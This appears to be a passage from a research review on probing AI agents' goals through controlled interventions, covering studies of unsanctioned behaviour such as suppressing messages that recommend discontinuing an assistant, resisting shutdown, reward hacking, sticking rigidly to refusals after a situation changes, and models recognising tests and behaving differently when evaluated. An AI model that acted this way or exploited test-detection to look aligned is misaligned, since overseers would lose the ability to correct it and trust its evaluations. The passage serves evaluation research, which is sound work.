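As in the rat experiment, the researchers change an outcome's value outside the task, then observe whether the behaviour changes. This design is also open to the error that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found in people. On some tasks, the models rarely recalled what they had learned from the documents, so a small gap there may only mean that they didn't recall the new belief.

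### Training on a corrupted reward

A tester can also train an agent on a deliberately wrong reward and see what policy it learns. This can show how easily training goes wrong, but, like retraining the coin agent on moved coins, it creates a new policy and doesn't reveal the existing one.

Højmark and colleagues compared two models with versions that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit flaws in their tests. For one coding-style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A tester who had only the retrained models would have greatly overestimated how much the originals sought reward.

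Training on documents also changes a model's weights, so the belief experiments don't examine a strictly frozen policy. But that training doesn't reward any behaviour, and both copies get the same amount of it, so general side effects should largely cancel out. Training on a corrupted reward, by contrast, directly reinforces the behaviour that the tester later measures.

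## Interventions on language-model agents

A language-model agent's situation is mostly text, so a tester can change the agent's instructions, history or tools by rewriting a few sentences. Two 2026 studies vary many parts of a task this way and run the same models on every version. One measures how much the models' performance drops, and the other how often they act in ways that people would disapprove of.

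### Corrupted information

In AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues applied three kinds of corruption (missing, irrelevant or wrong information) to each of four targets (the user's request, the written procedures, the carried-over context and the tool descriptions). They applied all 12 combinations to 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which has long tasks across ordinary software. Ten models attempted each task in its clean form and its 12 altered forms.

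A fall in success means little if the edit changed what counts as success or made it impossible. A separate language model therefore checks each edited task for four things:

- only the chosen target has changed
- the agent has the same goal, with the same expected answer
- at least one route still leads to that answer
- the task still runs

The researchers discard any edit that fails a check and generate another. Solvability is hardest to preserve when the edit removes something. In one task, the agent must calculate how much value an acquisition adds for the buyer. The correct answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars, where 17.1 is the multiple of earnings at which the market values the buyer, 4.5 is the multiple the buyer pays, and 466 is the target company's earnings. The edit deleted the 17.1 from the carried-over plan. The task was still solvable because the figure appeared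 twice in a slide deck and the agent could also ask a simulated user for it. The agent used neither source and instead multiplied 4.5 by 466, reporting 2,097, which is the price of the acquisition.

Every model did worse on the edited tasks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a loss of 26.4%. The average of the ten models' own percentage losses is 21.6% on APEX-Agents and 29.9% on Toolathlon. The Toolathlon figure is higher by this measure because several models with low clean scores lost an especially large share of them. Losses also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had similar clean scores on APEX-Agents (84 and 88), but Pro lost 4.4% and Flash lost 46.6%. Kimi-K3 lost only 2.5% on APEX-Agents but 28.1% on Toolathlon.

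Xu and colleagues conclude that where information is altered matters more than how, because edits to the same target tended to damage the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 for these edits, compared with 0.37 for edits that shared only the kind of corruption. The difference is small, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.15. Edits that shared neither had a correlation of 0.39, so sharing a kind of corruption made no visible difference. The most harmful target also varied. Edits to the procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while removing information from the user's request did the most harm on Toolathlon.

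The size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a fake one by 4.3. Each figure comes from only about 20 edits, but the pattern is plausible because an agent can discover that a tool is missing, whereas a tool with a false description still runs and gives no error.

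To see how these failures happen, the researchers read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the clean task and failed the edited one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that its input had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and continue. The agent seems to have been still trying to do its task under a false belief, rather than pursuing a rival goal.

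Some of these failures may be due to chance, because each model ran each version only once. A model that solves a task half the time regardless of the wording will succeed on the clean version and fail on the edited one in a quarter of pairs. Running the clean version twice would show how many such pairs to expect by chance.

### Twelve factors and unsanctioned behaviour

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) gave models opportunities for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning that a model acts on its own in ways that violate norms or human intentions. In one of their 11 simulated environments, an assistant picks out the Slack messages that a chief executive needs to see. The researchers check whether it suppresses a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant.

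They varied 12 factors independently of one another. Six are "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent that is protecting a goal.

| Strategic factors | Other factors |
|---|---|
| A stated goal in the instructions | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| A conflict between the AI's goals and people's | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| A threat to the AI | Instructions on how to reason |
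| Human review of the AI's actions | Amount of irrelevant content |
| Whether the action would have its intended effect | Date of the scenario |
| Whether the AI's reasoning is private | Name of the tag around the AI's reasoning |

They then fitted a logistic model:

$$P(\text{unsanctioned action})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12}))}}.$$

Here $b$ sets the starting rate for a particular model in a particular environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the contribution of factor $i$ at its current setting. Under this equation, each factor multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. Suppose an assistant suppresses the message in 5% of runs, or odds of 1 to 19. A factor that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 19, so the rate rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. If a second factor then triples the odds, they become 6 to 19 and the rate rises to 24%.

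Changes that are equal in percentage points can also differ in odds. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by 5.2, while a rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by only 1.17. Doubling the odds roughly doubles the rate when the behaviour is rare, but raises a 50% rate only to 67%.

The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much each group improved the statistical model's fit to the data, averaging over the order in which they added the groups. For example, if the strategic factors improved the fit by 60 units alone, the others by 40 alone, and all twelve by 90, the strategic factors would contribute 60 when added first and 50 when added second. The average is 55, so their share would be 55/90, or 61%. Their actual share was slightly over half, and it was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data.

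Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that a roughly equal split is hard to interpret. The share depends on which factors they chose and how forcefully they wrote each one. Several paragraphs about a conflict of goals will probably affect a model more than a passing hint that someone reviews its work.

The share of the strategic factors showed no clear trend with capability. Among individual factors, the most consistent trend was that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict. Much of this trend came from one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent, though I hesitate to call it misbehaviour.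 When they left out this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goal conflict and stated goals shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models. The trend is therefore weak evidence that capable models are more willing to defend a goal.

The agents behaved much the same whether or not an action would achieve anything. In some runs, for example, the user's calendar showed a meeting with the email's recipient later that day, so withholding the email wouldn't keep the information from the recipient. That should have given an agent less reason to withhold it if the aim was to influence the decision. But the clue was subtle, and the researchers don't know whether the models noticed it.

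The same kind of edit can produce quite different results in the two studies. Irrelevant material was the most damaging corruption on APEX-Agents. In Järviniemi and colleagues' environments, adding more of it was associated with more unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, less in Meta's and almost no change in Google's. Measuring both task performance and unsanctioned behaviour on the same tasks would be better than measuring either alone. If an agent still does the ordinary part of its job well after an edit but starts suppressing messages, a loss of competence is a poor explanation for the suppression.

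### Why a change in rate is better evidence than a rate

In another environment, a model reviews test transcripts from copies of itself and decides whether their deployment should continue. Some transcripts show cheating. Llama 3.3 70B recommended continuing in 7,107 of 7,118 runs. The researchers found that many models often failed to read all the transcripts, and a careless reviewer would produce the same rate, so the rate alone doesn't show a strong disposition to protect its copies.

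Even when a model clearly chose its action, how often it takes that action doesn't show why. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that resists shutdown. The model may be disposed to preserve itself, or the tester may have built a scenario that would push it into almost anything. To tell which, the tester can remove the threat of shutdown and leave everything else in place. If the model interferes just as often, self-preservation is a poor explanation, but if it interferes much less, the threat evidently mattered.

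Low rates of interference are ambiguous too. If a new model interferes with shutdown less than its predecessor did, it may care less about staying in operation, or it may just be less inclined to interfere with any procedure people have set up. To distinguish these explanations, a tester can use a threat to the model that doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. The tester can also vary whether interfering would change the outcome and check whether the rate changes.

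A change in rate can still mislead. For instance, the tester may have tuned the scenario with the threat in place until the model misbehaved, in which case almost any later edit would tend to lower the rate. The comparison also assumes that only the threat changed. Järviniemi and colleagues partly control for this in some runs by having the documents threaten a different AI or describe a milder restriction. These versions keep some of the original drama but reduce the model's own stake.

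### When the right action changes

In most of these tests, the right action stays the same and the tester checks whether the agent departs from it. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) instead append an update that makes the previously safe action harmful, then check whether the model changes its choice.

In one scenario, a process is writing heavily to a file server at the time of a scheduled compression job, so the cautious response is to log it and wait. The update reports that the process is scrambling files and has changed over 4,000 of them in 90 seconds. The right response is now to stop it immediately. Choi and Kwon measure persistence as

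$$P(\text{same action after the update}\mid\text{safe action before it}).$$

The condition excludes cases where the model got the original question wrong. Persistence suggests that the model is following a fixed rule, such as "don't intervene", without regard to the outcome that made it a good rule. Similarly, a rat may keep pressing a lever out of habit for food it no longer wants.

Across 12 models, the average rate of keeping the original answer after an update was 32.4% on 351 multiple-choice safety dilemmas and 15.1% on commonsense questions with similar updates. All 12 models kept their answers more often on the safety dilemmas, by margins ranging from 0.8 percentage points in Qwen3-32B to 55.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. The commonsense questions are only a rough control, because they have different numbers of options and their updates may be easier to apply. Since the models changed their answers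 on the safety dilemmas about two thirds of the time, most of them don't simply follow fixed rules about safety.

Choi and Kwon also used a language model to classify 121 failures in which the tested models explained their choices, and checked a sample of its labels by hand. Ten of the eleven tested models acknowledged the update every time, so those ten hadn't overlooked it. In 76% of the failures, the model's explanation was that it would refuse that kind of action regardless of the situation. This is better evidence of a fixed rule than the persistence rate is, though a model's explanation may not describe what determined its choice.

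Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed in that it treated the update as fabricated or manipulative in 67% of its 21 failures. An agent that doesn't believe the update has good reason to stick with its first choice. Choi and Kwon regard Claude's disbelief as excessive suspicion, partly because it showed none on the commonsense questions, though they accept that their measure may partly reflect justified distrust. People have far more reason to lie to an agent about a dangerous action than about a commonsense question, so selective distrust could be sensible.

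A tester could reduce this problem by letting the agent discover the change itself. In the server scenario, the agent could learn of the change by querying the file monitor instead of reading about it in the user's message. If it confirmed that the files were being scrambled and still chose to wait, a fixed rule would be a much better explanation.

Scoring such a test requires knowing the state of the environment as well as the action. In 24 further scenarios, three automatic filters that were given only the action flagged none of the harmful choices to wait or do nothing. A judge that was also given the current state flagged all of them.

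### Ambiguous instructions

Clearer instructions can make apparent self-preservation disappear. In one test, models resisted a shutdown so they could finish their task, but stopped resisting when the instructions were clearer. The researchers thought the models had been unsure which of two conflicting instructions took priority. Similarly, the coding agents tested by Ozer and Nti stopped cheating once the specification had priority.

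The main reply is that obeying a clear instruction doesn't show that the model saw no reason to avoid shutdown. It may have recognized that it couldn't finish the task once it was off, but given the instruction more weight. If so, the same reasoning could lead it to resist shutdown in situations where nobody has told it not to.

I think the clarified test is good evidence against a drive to survive above all else, but it can't settle this disagreement, because both sides predict compliance. A more informative test would vary whether the shutdown affects the task. If a model resists only when it has work left to finish, it is probably protecting the task. If it still resists when its work is done, or when another agent will finish it equally well, self-preservation is a more likely explanation. Testers should also report the exact instructions, because in Järviniemi and colleagues' study,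 instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour and instructions about acting independently were among the factors with the largest effects.

### When an edit reveals the test

An edit may change an agent's behaviour by making the scenario look artificial. A model that reads several emails about its own replacement may respond to the threat or to signs that the scenario is a test.

Järviniemi and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning for suspicion that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 was convinced that it was in a test or an artificial scenario in 5% of 6,794 transcripts and considered the possibility in another 25%. Goal conflict, which increased unsanctioned behaviour, also made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to voice such suspicions, at most roughly doubling the odds. The measured effect of goal conflict is therefore too small if suspicious models behave better, and too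 large if they treat the scenario as a game and play along. The data weren't strong enough to show which.

One of the reasoning tags, "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", has no bearing on the task but is common in published alignment tests. It had a small effect on the most capable models' behaviour, which fits the idea that models learn to recognize the signs of a test, even trivial ones.

#### What behaviour cannot exclude

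Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, sets out why more testing of the same kind can't solve this problem. Let $h$ be the history of the interaction and $z$ any signal that is correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompt. The agent's policy is then $\pi(a\mid h,z)$. Suppose that one agent never leaks a confidential document, while another refrains only when $z$ indicates a test. If every test contains the signal, both agents produce the same results:

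$$P_{\text{always}}(D)=P_{\text{when tested}}(D)\quad\text{for every possible set of test data }D.$$

No analysis of that data can tell them apart. The argument assumes that the agent can detect the signal and that its policy is flexible enough to depend on it. It applies equally to an agent that deceives its testers and to one that merely learned different habits for prompts that look like tests. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when it didn't. This shows that such policies can exist, but not that they are common.

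Despite the theorem, behavioural tests are still useful for finding failures, such as an agent leaking the document. But they can't show that an agent that behaves well in them would behave well elsewhere.

In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro argues that an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and real use only as far as its information about which one it is in allows. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the best possible observer, given everything the agent sees and does, could tell them apart only 55% of the time. The agent's rate of misconduct can then differ between the two by at most 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, the limit is 80 points. Making tests more realistic therefore reduces the largest possible difference, even if it never eliminates it.

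#### Measuring the effect

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make tests more realistic. In their tests, one language model plays the user and simulates the tools for the model being tested. It drafts several versions of each move, and a copy of the tested model criticizes whatever looks artificial and picks the most convincing version.

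They then showed the tested model one test transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the test in 10% of pairs before the revisions and 26% after. GPT-5.5 went from 1% to 6%. A model that couldn't tell the difference would pick the test 50% of the time, so even the revised tests were easy to recognize when the model was asked to compare.

Models voiced less suspicion in the revised tests. Concerning behaviour rose in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell in GPT-5.5. The harmful requests had also become subtler and more gradual, which made Sonnet 4.6 more likely to go along with them. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had come largely from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, which the revised tests no longer provoked. The results show that realism matters, but they don't isolate the effect of recognizing a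 test.

More direct experiments change only the cue that the model is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced the measured bias in almost every model tried. It may also have worked as a request to be careful, so a useful control would be a note that asks for care without mentioning a test.

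Researchers can also intervene inside the network by strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity associated with being tested. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening this pattern in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B lowered its rate of self-preserving choices from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing the pattern hardly changed the rate, possibly because the model seldom suspected a test to begin with. Before the intervention, only 0.8% of its responses contained words that indicate such suspicion.

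The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports a different result for another model. Suppressing an internal feature for "fake or suspicious content" reduced voiced suspicion and increased misaligned behaviour. This is consistent with the model behaving better when it suspects a test, but the speaker considers the causal question unsettled. Suppressing the feature might also make the model less wary of harmful requests, whether or not it thinks they are tests.

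A model's responses are a poor guide to whether it has detected a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. At each model's best layer, the classifiers distinguished test prompts from real conversations well above chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of suspicion, and the classifier's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would voice suspicion. A tester who discards only the transcripts in which a model voices suspicion could therefore keep many in which it recognized the test. However, the classifiers' success doesn't establish that the models recognized the tests, because test prompts and ordinary conversations also differ in subject and style, and a model's internal activity might reflect those differences without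 the model concluding that it is being tested.

To check whether the agent is responding to the threat or to a suspicion that it is being tested, the tester can run the scenario with and without the threat, each time with and without a note announcing a test. If the threat has about the same effect on the odds of the behavior with the note as without it, the agent recognizing the test is a less likely explanation for that effect. If the effect disappears when the note is present, the tester can't tell whether it came from the threat itself or from the suspicion the threat causes.

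Telling the agent that the situation is real is less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a marker when it detects a test. A note saying that the scenario wasn't an evaluation brought the marker close to zero. A note saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

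## Selecting tests and correcting for the search

A tester can rarely try every possible intervention, so it helps to estimate how much each one would reveal. Some methods compare rival explanations of the agent's behaviour and pick the test that best separates them. Others search for situations where the agent fails. Both save a lot of effort, but a scenario chosen for its result is weaker evidence than the same scenario chosen at random.

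### The expected gain from a test

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely possibilities is worth 1 bit, and a choice among four is worth 2. If $h$ is an account of the agent and $o$ is the outcome of a test, the expected information gain is

$$\text{gain}=H(o)-\sum_h P(h)\,H(o\mid h),\qquad H(o)=-\sum_o P(o)\log_2 P(o).$$

The first term is the tester's uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the tester knew which account was true.

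Suppose there are four equally likely accounts of the CoinRun agent: it seeks the coin, it moves right, it seeks the wall at the end, or it replays a memorized route. The tester is considering three tests:

- **Moving the coin:** the agent plays a new level with the coin on a ledge in the middle. A coin-seeker goes to the ledge. An agent that moves right and one that seeks the wall both end up at the wall. An agent with a memorized route falls into the first unfamiliar pit.
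- **Moving the start:** the agent plays a familiar level, with the coin by the wall as usual, but starts a few steps further along. The memorized jumps now come at the wrong places, so that agent falls. The other three reach the end.
- **Adding noise:** the picture is so noisy that any of the four agents falls into a pit half the time.

In the first two tests, each account predicts one clear outcome, so the second term is zero. Moving the coin has three possible outcomes, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the gain is

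$$\tfrac14\log_2 4+\tfrac12\log_2 2+\tfrac14\log_2 4=1.5\text{ bits}.$$

Moving the start has only two, with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4:

$$\tfrac14\log_2 4+\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac43=0.81\text{ bits}.$$

With the noise, the outcome has one full bit of uncertainty, and knowing the right account would not reduce it. The information gain is therefore zero, however badly the agent plays.

If the agent runs to the wall, as it generally did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, "moves right" and "seeks the wall" are still equally likely. Making the wall permeable then distinguishes them and gives the last bit. This second test is needed only half the time, so the two tests give 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 bits on average, which is all the initial uncertainty. A tester could also move the coin and make the wall permeable in the same level. The four accounts would then predict four different endings, and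 one run would give 2 bits.

How much information each test gives depends on what the tester already believes. An agent that trained on 100,000 different levels is very unlikely to have memorized one route. If the tester drops that explanation, moving the coin gives 0.92 bits, and moving the start gives no information because the other three explanations all predict the same outcome.

### When the predictions are unreliable

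A real coin-seeker sometimes misses its jump, so the table shows the expected gain when each account's predicted outcome happens only some of the time and the remaining probability is split equally among the other outcomes. The last column assumes the tester has already narrowed the accounts to "moves right" and "seeks the wall".

| Prediction comes true | Moving the coin | Moving the start | Permeable wall |
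|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 1.18 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Unreliable predictions can reverse the ranking of the tests. If the ledge is so hard to reach that the predictions hold only 60% of the time, moving the coin gives 0.20 bits, less than moving the start gives when its predictions hold 95% of the time. Making the ledge easier to reach would help more than adding runs on the hard one.

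Repeating a test helps if the errors are independent, as with an occasional missed jump, but not much if they have a common cause, such as a tendency to overshoot a permeable wall. If a wall-seeking agent has a 40% chance of having this weakness, and an agent that moves right always goes through the wall, the test gives 0.40 bits of information instead of 1. Running it a hundred times on the same agent adds no information, because an agent with the weakness will overshoot every time.

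The calculation also covers only the accounts on the list. An agent that wants coins but recognizes them only beside a wall would still run to the end of the level when the coin is moved, and the tester would wrongly eliminate "seeks the coin". If the tester added that account to the list, the calculation would show that moving the coin can't separate it from the other two accounts that predict the agent will end at the wall.

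### Choosing from a limited set of environments

When the candidates are rewards rather than four named accounts, there are infinitely many of them. For experimenters who can't build every environment they want, Amin and Singh give a method that picks environments one at a time from a fixed set.

Let $K(\mathcal E)$ be the set of rewards that are consistent with all the experiments so far, $\mathcal E$. The method measures progress by how much of the space of possible rewards it has eliminated:

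$$f(\mathcal E)=V-\text{Vol}(K(\mathcal E)),$$

where $V$ is an upper bound on the total volume. The volume can be weighted by a prior, in which case $V=1$ and $f$ is the prior probability eliminated so far. For each available environment, the method works out the least that the experiment could eliminate, given the rewards still in play and the behaviour that would be optimal under each. It then runs the environment where this minimum is largest.

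This is a worst-case version of the calculation above. In the coin example, moving the coin eliminates at least two of the four accounts and moving the start eliminates at least one, so moving the coin is also the first choice under this method.

Choosing greedily can miss a good combination of experiments, but Amin and Singh prove a limit on the loss. Let $\text{OPT}_n$ be the most that any strategy with $n$ experiments can guarantee to eliminate. Greedy selection gets within $\epsilon$ of it after

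$$B=n\ln(\text{OPT}_n/\epsilon)$$

experiments. The proof relies on diminishing returns, since an experiment never eliminates more when it comes later, after others have already removed some of the same candidates. If no single environment could close at least $1/n$ of the remaining gap to $\text{OPT}_n$, then $n$ environments together couldn't close all of it, which contradicts the definition of $\text{OPT}_n$. So each greedy step leaves at most a fraction $1-1/n$ of the gap. With a weighted volume, $n=5$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, 24 greedy experiments are guaranteed to do about as well as the best possible plan with five. That is a weak guarantee in absolute terms, but it holds for any set of environments.

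The exact choice is too hard to compute, so Amin and Singh approximated it in their maze experiments. In each round they generated 10 random mazes, tested them on 1,000 sampled rewards, and used the best. After 25 mazes, this greedy method had an average error of 0.27, against 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy method had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes, and the random methods seemed to have stopped improving.

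Some differences between rewards aren't worth an experiment. If every level the agent will ever play has a solid wall, it hardly matters whether the agent moves right or seeks the wall. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) therefore choose environments by Bayesian regret. They take the policy that does best on average under the observer's current beliefs about the reward, and look for the environment where that policy falls furthest short of what someone who knew the reward could achieve. Once that shortfall is zero everywhere, the observer's average reward leads to optimal behaviour in every available environment, even if some uncertainty about the reward remains. The measure also tends to rule out impossible environments, where even knowing the reward wouldn't help.

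### Learning from weaker agents where a strong one will fail

All these methods need a list or a space of candidate goals. A tester with no candidates in mind can instead look for situations where the agent fails and diagnose the failures afterwards. But a well-trained agent may fail so rarely that random testing finds nothing.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. The typical trained agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A random test as long as its training, about 300,000 episodes, would still have had about a 6.5% chance of producing no falls.

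Their solution uses the falls from earlier in training, when the agent was worse. They train a neural network on each earlier episode's starting conditions, its stage of training, and whether it ended in failure. The network learns to predict the probability of failure from any starting condition. To find a failure in the final agent, they sample many starting conditions, run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeat until it fails.

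The experiments covered five agents on each of two tasks. The method took a median of 33 episodes to make the humanoid fall. It took a median of 5 episodes to make a simulated car hit a wall, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. The median reduction in episodes relative to random testing was a factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for the car. A simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, needed a median of about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those conditions.

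The network can also help to estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use. The researchers sample dangerous starting conditions more often than they naturally occur and then correct for it with importance weights:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t.$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often condition $x$ occurs naturally, $q(x)$ is how often the test uses it, and $C_t$ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. If the test uses a pose 100 times as often as it occurs naturally, each fall from that pose counts as a hundredth of a fall. Getting within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car.

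Errors in the network don't bias this estimate as long as every condition that can cause failure has some chance of being selected. But they can make it unreliable. If the network rates a dangerous condition as safe, the test will seldom include it, and most estimates will be too low.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in roughly the same ways as the final one. This is plausible for failures like falling over, but less so for pursuing a wrong goal, which may become visible only once an agent is competent. An early CoinRun agent, for example, fails mostly by dying in pits. A predictor trained on its failures would point to levels with difficult pits, but the final agent's most interesting failure is to cross all the pits and run past the coin.

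### Finding the most likely failure

Some failures are always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the agent's lane too late for any driver to avoid a collision. *Adaptive stress testing* therefore looks for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives a full account of the method, which dates from 2015.

The inputs are a simulator containing the system under test and a model of how likely each disturbance $x$ is in state $s$. A disturbance might be a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. The objective is to find the sequence of disturbances that maximizes

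$$\prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the sequence ending in a failure.}$$

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances. At each step it receives $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$, so a higher sum of these rewards means a more probable sequence. At the end it receives a bonus if the system failed, or otherwise a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing. The penalty helps a lot because the search can use it to compare harmless runs. The search returns the most likely failure it has found, which may not be the most likely one that exists.

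Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found 18 failures from 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and 25 from 100 with three. In a comparison on two-aircraft situations with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

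In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds it took a pilot to respond, so the one told to climb was below the other when it began climbing. In others, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were told to climb at the same rate, a problem the developers already knew about.

Another version of the method looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Lee and colleagues collected 27,000 paths from 2,700 starting situations, and 28 of them led to near collisions under ACAS X but not under its predecessor, TCAS. Searching for near collisions under TCAS but not ACAS X gave 39. These comparisons are easier to interpret because the other system's success suggests that the situation was survivable. They aren't perfectly matched, since the disturbances can differ once the systems start to behave differently.

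Researchers have since used the method on other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur, and found them more efficiently, than the tree search used for aircraft. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied adaptive stress testing to ships. Their search steers several vessels towards a ship with a collision-avoidance system, and its reward discourages implausibly abrupt turns. The search receives only part of the simulator's state, so it keeps a memory of earlier observations. The trained search still worked when the researchers switched to another version of the collision-avoidance system, so retesting each update could take less work.

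The tester can define any event as a "failure" in these searches. For the coin agent, it could be reaching the end of the level alive without the coin. That definition excludes deaths in pits, so the search would target competent behaviour that misses the intended goal.

### Mapping weaknesses in a football team

A search for one worst case tends to return the same weakness many times. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, which looks for many different weaknesses at once. They used it on TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football.

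The inputs are TiZero, a set of 51 reference teams, and a way to place the ball and the players anywhere on the pitch. The reference teams are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. For a starting position $\theta$ and a reference team $\pi_R$, the search maximizes

$$V^\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V^\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T),$$

where $\pi_T$ is TiZero and $V$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second does and 0 if neither does. A high value means that the reference team does better against TiZero than TiZero does against itself from the same position.

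The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by the location of the ball and keeps the highest-scoring position found for each cell and reference team. It repeatedly takes a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly, and plays out the new position. If the new position scores higher than the one stored in its cell, it replaces the stored one. The output is a map of where TiZero is weak, with an example for each part of the pitch.

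In about 90% of the positions found, a nominally weaker team outperformed TiZero, and the reference teams scored within a short episode about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles when it could have moved somewhere better, and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its defenders also struggled to stop opponents who ran slowly.

For each of these failures, another team did better from the same position, so the position wasn't hopeless. But the failures don't show that TiZero has a goal other than winning. It may not have learned the offside rule, and an own goal could come from a misjudgement in an unusual position.

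### Existence and frequency

A single reproducible failure proves that the agent can fail in that way, however long the search took, but it provides almost no evidence about how common the failure is.

In the aircraft study, the search found near collisions from 18% of its two-aircraft starting situations. When other researchers sampled nearly six million encounters based on the same statistical model of air traffic, the estimated probability of a near collision with a later ACAS X prototype was about 0.017%, roughly a thousand times lower. The 18% measures how often hostile manoeuvres can cause a near collision. Similarly, TiZero did slightly better than the reference teams from random positions, despite the positions where it did worse. Wins by opponents trained to beat one agent also don't measure how often that agent would lose to ordinary opponents.

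A search can also exaggerate how bad its worst cases are. MADRID rates each position by its average result over four repetitions and keeps the highest-rated position in each cell. Suppose a reference team would score from a certain kind of position half the time, while TiZero never scores against itself there. The true value is 0.5, but there is a 1 in 16 chance that the reference team scores in all four repetitions and the position is rated 1. If the search tries 16 such positions, it has a 64% chance of rating at least one of them 1. Replaying the stored positions, without letting the new results change which ones are stored, gives a fair estimate of how dangerous they are.

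Uesato and colleagues' importance weights correct for the search more directly, but only because the researchers know how much more often they sampled each starting condition than it would normally occur. Nobody knows that ratio for a scenario that a person rewrote by hand until a model misbehaved.

### Tuning a scenario until the agent misbehaves

Language models seldom misbehave in the first draft of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in their early versions, so they revised the scenarios to produce some. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis, where researchers use the same results to choose a scenario and to draw conclusions from it.

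Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a company plans to replace a model. In every version, the model misbehaves 10% of the time, with or without the threat of replacement. The tester runs each version ten times and keeps the one with the most misconduct. By chance, that version will show about three cases in ten on average. The tester then removes the threat, runs the scenario again and gets about one in ten. The threat appears to have tripled the rate, but the rate fell only because the tester had picked a version whose first result was high by chance. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

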